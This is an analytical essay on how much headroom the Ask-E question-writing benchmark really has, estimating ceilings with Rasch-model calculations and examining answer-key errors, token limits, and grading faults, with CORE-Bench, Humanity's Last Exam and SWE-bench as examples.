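Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration rate of 44.9% leaves 55.1 points of headroom if a perfect question writer could reach 100%. Pratt and colleagues use that standard when they say the best models fall well below perfect performance. But a session also depends on two solvers that may answer the same question differently each time, which the writer can't control.

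Suppose one solver answers a certain question correctly 80% of the time and the other 30% of the time. The first is right alone in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of sessions, and the second is right alone in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. A writer that asked this question every time would succeed in 62% of sessions. For any success probabilities p and q, the chance of a calibrated result is:

P(calibrated) = p(1 - q) + q(1 - p)

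This is 100% only if one solver always succeeds and the other always fails.

Ask-E's solvers answer with some randomness because they run at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared models on many benchmarks and measured separately how much noise came from variation between repeated answers to the same question and how much came from the choice of questions. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, variation between repeated answers tended to contribute more noise.

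### The ceiling under the Rasch model

Pratt and colleagues don't estimate a ceiling, but one can be calculated from the Rasch model. Let D be the gap in ability between the two solvers, and x the distance from the question's difficulty to the point midway between them. The stronger solver's odds of success are then u = exp(D/2 - x), and the weaker solver's are v = exp(-D/2 - x). Since a probability is odds / (1 + odds), the chance of a calibrated result becomes:

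P(calibrated) = (u + v) / ((1 + u)(1 + v)) = cosh(D/2) / (cosh(x) + cosh(D/2))

Here cosh(t) is (exp(t) + exp(-t)) / 2, which has its lowest value, 1, at t = 0. The best question is therefore the one exactly midway between the solvers, and the ceiling is:

cosh(D/2) / (1 + cosh(D/2))

| Ability gap D | Stronger solver's chance on the best question | Weaker solver's chance | Highest calibration rate | Share of calibrated results in which only the weaker solver is right |
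|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% | 79% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 95% | 5% | 91% | 0.2% |

Even with a gap of 4, which is large, a perfect writer would miss about one session in five.

If one solver gets a question right half the time, the chance of a calibrated result is 50% whatever the other solver does. A perfect writer could therefore reach at least 50% on any pair of solvers for which such a question exists, provided the cross-check solver answers it reliably. This doesn't depend on the Rasch model. Gemini 3.1 Pro very probably has at least five points left to gain, though five is far less than 55.

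### How far apart are Ask-E's solvers?

The last column of the table gives a way to estimate the gap. In the Rasch model, the ratio between two solvers' odds of success is the same for every question, a property that Truong and Koyejo discuss as "specific objectivity". The weaker solver's share of the calibrated results is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(D)), however well the writer chose its questions.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that share was 8.8% over all pairs, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.3 and a ceiling of about 64%. Gemini would then have 19 points of headroom. For the pairs with one clearly smaller and one clearly larger solver, the share was 3.1%, which corresponds to a gap of 3.4 and a ceiling of 74%.

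These estimates are rough. The 8.8% combines pairs with very different gaps, so the true ceiling can be higher than the average suggests. If half of the calibrated results came from pairs in which the weaker solver never won alone, and half from pairs in which it won 17.6% of the time, the total would still be 8.8%, but the average ceiling would be 78%. Two other features of the data make the estimated ceiling too high. Pairs with wide gaps produce more calibrated results, so they count for more than their share of the 190 pairs. The way Pratt and colleagues identify the weaker solver also makes the 8.8% somewhat too low, and therefore the ceiling somewhat too high.

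### Questions that beat the formula

In the Rasch model, every question separates solvers equally sharply, but in practice some questions separate them more sharply than others. Truong and Koyejo describe a common extension, the two-parameter model, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a number for each question, called its discrimination. A discrimination of 2 doubles the effective gap between two solvers, so for solvers with a gap of 2 it would raise the ceiling from 61% to 79%.

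A writer can make a question sharper by combining many small steps in it. In SepaRank's example, two solvers get each step right 99% and 95% of the time. The gap between them on a single step is 1.65 logits, for which the Rasch ceiling is 58%. But on a question with 32 such steps, the first solver gets them all right 72% of the time and the second 19%, and the question is calibrated 64% of the time.

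Questions that target a specific weakness could reach much higher rates. If one solver can use a method that the other can't, the first may nearly always succeed and the second nearly always fail, even if their general abilities are equal. Ask-E counts the result whichever solver has the weakness. For two models from different developers, a writer that knew all their weaknesses might get close to 100%.

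It is unclear how many weaknesses of this kind exist. Wang found that models with similar overall scores also tend to do similarly on individual questions. When two models were compared on MATH-500, the noise from differences between questions was typically less than half the noise from repeated answers. This suggests most ordinary questions don't expose a large weakness in just one of two similar models. But a perfect writer needs only one exceptional question per pair, and averages over ordinary questions can't rule out that such a question exists. Wang also cites earlier work in which Rasch-type models fitted language models' answers poorly, another reason not to treat 64% as a limit.

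Ask-E's own results may already exceed the Rasch estimate of 74% on clearly separated pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's minimum rate of 60% on these pairs assumes that the three Gemini solvers count as large. If Pratt and colleagues left those three out of this comparison, there were 30 pairs instead of 48, and the rate was 96%. The Rasch estimate would then be far too low for these pairs.

### Making the solvers less random

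The ceiling also depends on how the benchmark runs its solvers. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how often four models solved each of a large set of questions at different temperatures. They typically collected 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Most questions followed one of two patterns. Either the model always succeeded at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose, or it always failed at zero, did best at some higher temperature and did worse above that.

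At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer every time, apart from outside sources of randomness. If Ask-E ran its solvers this way, p and q would each be 0 or 1, and the ceiling would be 100% for every pair with at least one question that separates them.

The higher ceiling wouldn't make Ask-E a better test. A solver that sometimes gives a right answer and sometimes a wrong one at a temperature of 0.7 would give the same answer every time at zero, perhaps for no good reason, and the writer would get credit for that consistency. Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reading computer code, show something similar. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the noise came from the choice of questions, and at 0.8 most of it came from variation among repeated answers, but the total was about the same.

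A better remedy would be to ask each solver several times and count it as correct if most of its answers are right. For two solvers whose abilities differ by 2 and a question midway between them, asking five times would raise the stronger solver's pass rate from 73% to 88% and lower the weaker one's from 27% to 12%. The ceiling for ordinary Rasch questions would rise from 61% to 78%. The extra answers would help only where there is a real gap, since solvers of equal ability would stay at 50%.

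### Credit for chance splits

When two solvers are equally able, a writer can still succeed in 50% of its sessions by writing questions that each solver gets right half the time. With an ability gap of 1, the ceiling is only three points higher, so Ask-E gives very little reward for finding a small but real difference between solvers.

Ordinary questions would produce fewer chance splits. Wang uses a formula that fits the spread of success rates on real benchmarks well. It implies that two runs of the same model, with average accuracy p, disagree on a fraction p(1 - p) of the questions, or 25% when p is one half. The figure is 25% rather than 50% because the model nearly always solves many of the questions and almost never solves many others. A writer that looked for questions between these extremes could roughly double the number of chance splits.

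That search takes some skill, since the writer has to judge what a solver finds difficult. But the result is evidence that the writer found a question of medium difficulty for both solvers, though Pratt and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the writer found a difference between them.

The Rasch model predicts that even splits will occur mostly among pairs of similar ability, as they did in Ask-E. Each solver should win half of the calibrated results when the ability gap is 0, but the weaker one should win only 12% when the gap is 2. Pratt and colleagues offer another explanation, that a solver can be weaker overall and still better at a particular question. Both explanations are plausible, and asking the same question again would help tell them apart. The winner would keep changing if the split was due to chance, but would usually stay the same if the solvers had different strengths.

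One way to remove the credit for chance is to subtract a point whenever only the weaker solver is right. If two solvers are equal, each is equally likely to be the only one who is right, so the points cancel out on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 778 calibrated sessions, in which only the stronger solver was right, and 75 sessions in which only the weaker one was. The difference is 703, or 37.0% of its 1,900 sessions. Under the Rasch model, the ceiling for this score is tanh(D/4), which is 0% for equal solvers, 46% at a gap of 2 and 76% at a gap of 4.

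The 37.0% is probably a little too high, for the same reason that the 8.8% is too low. This scoring would also penalize a writer for finding something that the weaker solver is truly better at, and it requires a ranking of the solvers.

Ask-E could run a simpler check that needs no ranking by adding 20 pairs in which both members are copies of the same solver. At ten sessions per pair, this would take 200 extra sessions per writer. Any calibrated result on these pairs would be due to chance, so the calibration rate on them would measure how much credit a writer can get when there is no gap between the two solvers.

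### Measuring the ceiling

Pratt and colleagues have released records of Ask-E sessions, which could put a lower bound on the true ceiling. If the records cover all five writers, there are about 50 final questions for each pair of solvers. The procedure could be:

1. Ask both solvers each of the 50 questions ten more times, at the original settings, and estimate p and q.
2. Pick the five questions with the highest estimated chance of a calibrated result.
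3. Ask both solvers each of these five another 100 times, and use only the new answers to choose the best one.
4. Ask that question 100 times more, calculate p(1 - q) + q(1 - p) from the last set of answers, and average the results over all 190 pairs.

Fresh answers are needed after each choice because the best of 50 noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck, and reusing it would make the ceiling too high. For solvers that succeed 73% and 27% of the time, 100 answers from each would give a standard error of about three points for a single pair, and much less for the average over all pairs.

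The whole procedure would take about 418,000 answers, a little over four times as many as the boundary solvers gave in the original sessions. That is feasible, because Orly and colleagues collected 1,500 answers to a single question at a single temperature. Two of their four models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS 20B, are also boundary solvers in Ask-E, so the MATH-500 measurements could give a first estimate for one of the 190 pairs if the other settings are close enough.

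If the average were 75%, a perfect writer could reach at least 75%, since it could ask the same questions. It might do better with questions that none of the five models wrote, so the procedure can't give an upper bound. But one could add each writer's questions in turn and check how much the average rises. If the fifth writer's questions hardly changed the average, the five models would probably be near the limit for the kind of question they write.

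The same answers would test the Rasch model. Suppose two solvers succeed 73% and 27% of the time on one question. On an easier question, where the stronger solver succeeds 90% of the time, the model predicts that the weaker one will succeed 55% of the time. If the weaker solver succeeded only 20% of the time, that question would separate the two more than the model predicts.

The measurement would need repeating whenever the solvers change. Pratt and colleagues plan to replace the current solvers with stronger ones as models improve, so that Ask-E keeps getting harder. New solvers that are closer together in ability would lower the ceiling. But Wang found that better models tend to have more questions that they solve almost always or almost never, which could raise it. A writer's calibration rate could therefore go up or down between editions even if the writer stayed the same.

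### How much of the range have models used?

A floor is needed as well as a ceiling to say how far the models have come. Gemini's rate of 16.3% without trial questions can serve as a provisional floor, because it shows what a strong writer achieved with no information about the pair. The share of the available range that a writer has used is then:

(calibration rate - floor) / (ceiling - floor)

| Question writer | Calibration rate | Share of range used if the ceiling is 100% | Share of range used if the ceiling is 70% |
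|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% | 25% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% | 25% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% | 13% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 11% | 17% |

The best writer still has two thirds of the range left to improve if the ceiling is 100%, but less than half if the ceiling is 70%. The writers rank in the same order either way.

The floor is as uncertain as the ceiling, because a writer with no more information than Gemini had could score higher by luck. For example, a writer might pick questions blindly, so that the number of solvers who can answer each one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. If each solver either can or can't answer a given question, this writer would score 33.3% on average, more than Qwen3.5-4B or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is only 17% of the way from that floor to 100%, or 32%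 of the way to 70%.

One could even argue for a floor of 52.6%, the rate from always asking one question that half of the solvers can answer. Someone could find such a question by trying out questions on the solvers beforehand, without judging any particular pair.

### Headroom without validity

Even a large and well-measured headroom wouldn't show that Ask-E measures ability. Pratt and colleagues give guessing a number between one and a million as an example of a useless question. A test of such questions would have an average score of 0.0001%, which leaves nearly full headroom when measured against 100%, but greater ability wouldn't help any participant score higher.

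Scores could still rise if the tester always chose the same number and it leaked into the models' training data. Later models might then score 100%, which would mean the headroom was real, but they would only have learned a number. Similarly, a future question writer could raise its calibration rate by asking every pair of solvers the same well-chosen question, without getting better at judging how two solvers differ.

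## Which scoring faults make headroom look larger than it is?

Wrong answer keys, faulty tests and limits on length, like randomness in the solvers' answers, can keep even a perfect question writer below 100%. These faults are easiest to see in ordinary benchmarks, where people can check each question by hand.

### How a few wrong keys become half the gap

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong for five of them. Someone who answers every question correctly scores 95. If the best model scores 90, up to five of its ten points of apparent headroom come from errors in the key. The number is smaller if the model matched some of the wrong answers, either by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key or by having seen the key in training. If it matched two, only three of the ten missing points come from errors in the key.

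The same five errors matter much less when scores are low. If the best score is 40, they account for at most 5 of the 60 missing points, but if it is 94, they could account for 5 of the 6. A benchmark can therefore look sound for years before most of the questions that models still miss are faulty ones.

### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. In December 2025 its maintainers declared it solved in a post called *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. After the researcher Nicholas Carlini had told them about grading errors, they checked Claude Opus 4.5's answers by hand, and the model's score rose from 78% to 95%.

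Scores on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, move in steps of 2.2 points, which implies 45 tasks. A score of 78% therefore meant ten failures, and two remained after the corrections. The maintainers dropped one task because the paper's dataset was no longer online. In most of the other corrected cases, the agent's original answer was right.

Some of the errors arose because the maintainers ran each paper's code three times and accepted only answers within the range that those runs predicted. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, and a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake. Other tasks allowed more than one reasonable reading. Nobody noticed much of this when the best agents scored about 20%, because the agents' own mistakes caused most of the failures.

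The software around the model affected the score even more than the grading did. Before any regrading, Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the maintainers' own agent software and 78% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The best score with the maintainers' software was 51%, from Opus 4.1, which left an apparent 49 points of headroom. Changing the software and regrading the answers reduced that to five points without a new model.

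Only Opus 4.5 has a hand-checked score on the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still listed at 62%, and some of its failures may also be grading errors, so comparing that score with Opus 4.5's 95% could exaggerate the difference between the models.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each problem, its answer and its reference solution. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because they couldn't establish whether the question was valid.

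One question with a wrong answer key was about a method for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the share of the draft that the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The answer in the key was slightly less than 1, on the grounds that computer chips' calculations differ slightly. In theory the answer is exactly 1, so a model that gave the correct answer would have been marked wrong.

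The corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2's from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Its overall gain of 9.9 points implies that those questions made up about a quarter of the test.

For Gemini, the best of the seven models in the results table, about 21 of the 60 missing points came from questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed. Up to a third of its apparent headroom was therefore on faulty questions, but it gained only eight of those points after the corrections and still missed the other 13. The corrections broke a tie but otherwise didn't change the order of the seven models, so faulty questions can evidently distort headroom a lot while barely affecting rankings.

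The audit may be biased towards higher scores. Reviewers have more reason to recheck a question when several models agree on an answer that differs from the key than when the models make the same mistake as the key. Adding missing information to a problem can also make it easier. The ceiling is unknown because 689 questions remain uncertain. If a perfect participant would match the key on none of them, the ceiling is only 72%.

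### Two tests of software repair

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because an older model, o3, had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). One set of tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name failed.

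Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the best model was 19.1 points short of a perfect score. If it failed all of them, only 2.7 points of real headroom remained. It probably didn't fail them all, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task description left out, which it had apparently learned from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and published no corrected score, so the real headroom remains unclear.

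OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and then found similar problems there. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and engineers then examined. The agent review, in which a researcher made the final judgement, counted 200 as broken, and the engineers counted 249.

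Yet the best models pass 80.3% of the tasks. If every broken task were unsolvable, no model could pass more than 70%, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests are too lax and accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Lax tests understate headroom and overly strict ones overstate it, and the top score alone can't show the size of either error. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

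### Solvers that run out of space

Ask-E has no fixed list of questions for experts to correct, but its scoring can go wrong in both directions too.

Each boundary solver has 6,000 tokens to answer the final question. The program looks for the boxed answer that the instructions require and, if it finds none, takes the last word of the reply. A solver that runs out of tokens halfway through a calculation is therefore nearly always marked wrong.

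Pratt and colleagues consider this acceptable. They argue that an uncertain model tends to repeat flawed reasoning instead of committing to an answer, so running out of tokens is a strong sign that it couldn't solve the question. That is plausible when a model is stuck, but less so when the question takes a lot of working. Suppose a question needs 40 routine steps. A model that uses 100 tokens per step finishes well within the limit, while one that uses 200 runs out, even if it makes no mistakes. The question would then separate the models by how concisely they write.

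This could matter most for the two solvers based on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. They appear in 37 of the 190 pairs. Pratt and colleagues don't report how often any solver runs out of tokens.

The token limit can raise or lower the calibration rate. If both solvers could have answered a question but one runs out of tokens, a question that was too easy counts as calibrated. If only one solver could have answered and that solver runs out, a calibrated question counts as too hard. The first case is probably more common, since all five writers' misses are mostly questions that are too easy.

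Suppose both solvers could answer the question in 50% of sessions and exactly one could in 40%. If a solver that could answer runs out of tokens 5% of the time, 4.75% of sessions change from too easy to calibrated and 2% from calibrated to too hard. The calibration rate rises from 40% to about 43%, which makes the headroom look slightly smaller than it is.

The 4,000-token limit on trial questions may mislead the writer. A solver might run out of tokens on a trial question, then answer the same question correctly in the final round, where the limit is 6,000. A writer that sensibly reused the question would then get a result of "too easy".

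### Wrong keys and misread answers

If Ask-E's three cross-check answers agree on a wrong result and both boundary solvers are right, neither solver matches the key, so the question counts as too hard when it was too easy. This gives the wrong reason for the writer's failure but doesn't change the calibration rate, because the session fails either way.

Other combinations do change it:

| What happens | Correct result | Recorded result | Effect on calibration rate |
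|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key, both solvers right | Too easy | Too hard | None |
| Wrong key, one solver right, the other wrong in a different way | Calibrated | Too hard | Lowers it |
| Wrong key, both solvers wrong, one with the same answer as the key | Too hard | Calibrated | Raises it |
| Wrong key, one solver right, the other with the same answer as the key | Calibrated | Calibrated, but with the wrong solver as the winner | None |
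| Right key, both solvers right, but the program misreads one answer | Too easy | Calibrated | Raises it |
| Right key, one solver right, but the program misreads its answer | Calibrated | Too hard | Lowers it |

Pratt and colleagues would object to calling all of these faults, because they see the answer key as one more answer in the pattern that the writer has to produce, and it doesn't need to be true. But if a weak solver and the cross-check solver make the same mistake, and a stronger solver avoids it, the writer earns a reward for a question on which the stronger solver is marked wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a calibrated question lies between two levels of ability.

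The scoring program may misread an answer if the solver forgets to put it in a box. If the reply ends with "so there are 42 strings", the program takes "strings" as the answer. The Token Games has a similar weakness. In one duel, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for a short piece of code that produces its own text. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended answer but put it in the quotation marks used for formatting code, so Henniger and Poesia's program gave the point to Gemini.

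The language model that looks for right answers in an unusual form reviews only mismatches, so it can change a mark from wrong to right but not the reverse. If it is too lenient, it will make some calibrated questions seem too easy.

### How much of Ask-E's headroom could be wrong keys?

Wrong answer keys can't explain most of the gap between Gemini's rate and 100%. A wrong key can lower the rate only by making a calibrated question look too hard. Roughly 11% of sessions ended as too hard or without a question, and even if all of them were really calibrated, Gemini's rate would be about 56%.

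A wrong key can produce a "too easy" result only if both boundary solvers and all three runs of the cross-check solver give the same wrong answer. This can happen with a trick question, but it is unlikely to explain many of Gemini's too-easy results. Ask-E's writers therefore seem to write many questions that both solvers can answer. In CORE-Bench, by contrast, faults explained most of the remaining failures.

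### Writers that produce no question

The writer has 10,000 tokens for its last reply and can't retry if it produces no question. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost roughly 8% of its sessions this way. It ran at high reasoning effort and may have run out of tokens.

If DeepSeek had done as well in those sessions as in the rest, its calibration rate would be about 40.4% instead of 37.2%. That would be three points higher than Qwen3.5-27B's rate, or nearly two standard errors. Ask-E isn't supposed to measure how well a model keeps to a limit.

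Two smaller faults can have the same effect. The 200-word limit on questions keeps a writer's stray text from using up the solvers' tokens, but it also cuts off the end of any sound question that is longer. If a writer fails to produce its fourth trial question, the next message tells it to put its solution under one heading and then shows an example with a different heading. This inconsistency would mostly affect writers already having trouble with the format.

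### Reasoning effort

Many models let users choose how much the model reasons before replying, and question writing seems to depend heavily on this setting. In The Token Games, GPT-5.5 won with 38.2% of the puzzles it wrote at high effort and 9.5% at low effort. The share of other models' puzzles it solved fell much less, from 97.6% to 89.3%. Claude Opus 4.7's win rate as a writer fell from 16.9% to 12.3%.

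Much of GPT-5.5's drop came from wrong answers to its own puzzles, which rose from 10% at high effort to 66% at low effort. Among the puzzles it answered correctly, the share that the opponent got wrong fell only from 42% to 28%. If GPT-5.5 had answered its own puzzles as reliably at low effort as at high effort, that 28% would have given it a win rate of about 26%. Ask-E ignores the writer's own answer, so low effort may reduce scores less there. But the 26% figure is only a rough guide, because the puzzles GPT-5.5 could still answer at low effort were probably its easier ones.

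*MathDuels* penalizes wrong answers less harshly, but effort still makes a big difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating as a writer drops from 1624 at high effort to 1208 at low effort, which moves it from first place to tenth of 19. A solver with a 50% chance on a problem rated 1624 would have a 92% chance on one rated 1208. GPT-5.4 mini lost only 127 points, so the effect varies a good deal between models.

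Ask-E ran both of its Gemini writers at low effort, so the same model may be able to score above the top result of 44.9% at higher effort. As with CORE-Bench, a gain from changed test conditions could be mistaken for progress in AI.

Higher effort might not help as much as it does in MathDuels, where harder questions are always better. A fair test would also need a larger token limit.

The solvers' settings matter in a different way. With more reasoning, they could answer harder questions, and the target would move for every writer.

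### What the existing safeguards miss

Ask-E's rule that three cross-check answers must agree filters out inconsistent answers, but not mistakes the solver makes consistently. If the solver makes a particular mistake 10% of the time, all three answers will contain it in only one session in 1,000. But if a question is misleading enough that the solver makes the same mistake 90% of the time, all three will contain it in 73% of sessions.

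The cross-check rule also rejects some good questions. If the cross-check solver gets a hard but sound question right 90% of the time, its three answers will disagree at least 27% of the time. Since the rule rejects at most 1% of any writer's sessions, this can't have lowered the rates by more than one percentage point. It could become a bigger problem with stronger boundary solvers, because the questions would need to be closer to the limit of what the cross-check solver can answer.

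Regrading with Claude Opus 5 can reveal mistakes that only Gemini makes, and it changed no calibration rate by more than 0.6 points. But Pratt and colleagues report only the net change. If 3% of sessions became calibrated and 2.5% stopped being calibrated, the rate would move by just 0.5 points, even though 5.5% of sessions were classified differently under the two keys. Regrading also can't detect a mistake that both models make.

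MathDuels' two verifiers agree 97.5% of the time on whether to exclude a problem, mainly because both keep nearly all of them. Two verifiers that each excluded 2% of problems at random would agree 96% of the time.

The check on answers is more informative. The verifiers disagreed on two problems, and when the researchers solved these by hand, they found that each verifier had been wrong once. After each verifier made two more attempts and the researchers took its most common answer, both verifiers got the two problems right. However, the researchers didn't check by hand whether the verifiers had also agreed on wrong answers.

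Verification has another gap on the hardest problems, because the verifier has to choose from the answers it receives. If none is correct, it can only exclude the problem or accept a wrong answer. These problems also raise a writer's rating the most. Still, the verifier gives more protection than SepaRank has, where a writer can deliberately commit to a false answer.

### Checks that would expose the remaining faults

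Several of these faults would be cheap to measure in Ask-E, since Pratt and colleagues have already released session records.

1. Count how often solvers run out of tokens, and rerun only those answers with a limit of, say, 24,000. If many calibrated questions turn out to be too easy, the benchmark has been rewarding long questions.
2. Have mathematicians check a sample of sessions by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro has roughly 200 that ended as "too hard". If the mathematicians checked 100 of them at random and found no wrong key, the true share would probably be below 3%, and wrong keys could have cost Gemini no more than about 0.3 points. They should check successful sessions too, without knowing the recorded result, because an audit of failures alone can only raise the score.
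3. Run each writer at low, medium and high effort with a larger token limit, and publish all three rates. This would show how much of the headroom disappears when the same model has more time to reason.
4. Give a writer that produces no question one more try, and report the calibration rate with and without the second attempt.
5. Publish how many sessions changed in each direction when Claude Opus 5 regraded them, and have a person settle the disagreements.
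6. Mix in questions with known flaws, such as a missing condition or two valid answers, and count how many the cross-check solver or verifier catches. Agreement between two models can't show this, because they may overlook the same flaw.

The hand checks would need to be repeated as models improve. CORE-Bench's maintainers validated each paper's results by hand before releasing the benchmark, but many of the grading errors appeared only when an agent became good enough to solve tasks in ways the maintainers hadn't expected. Similarly, a stronger question writer could produce sound questions that today's cross-check solver consistently gets wrong.
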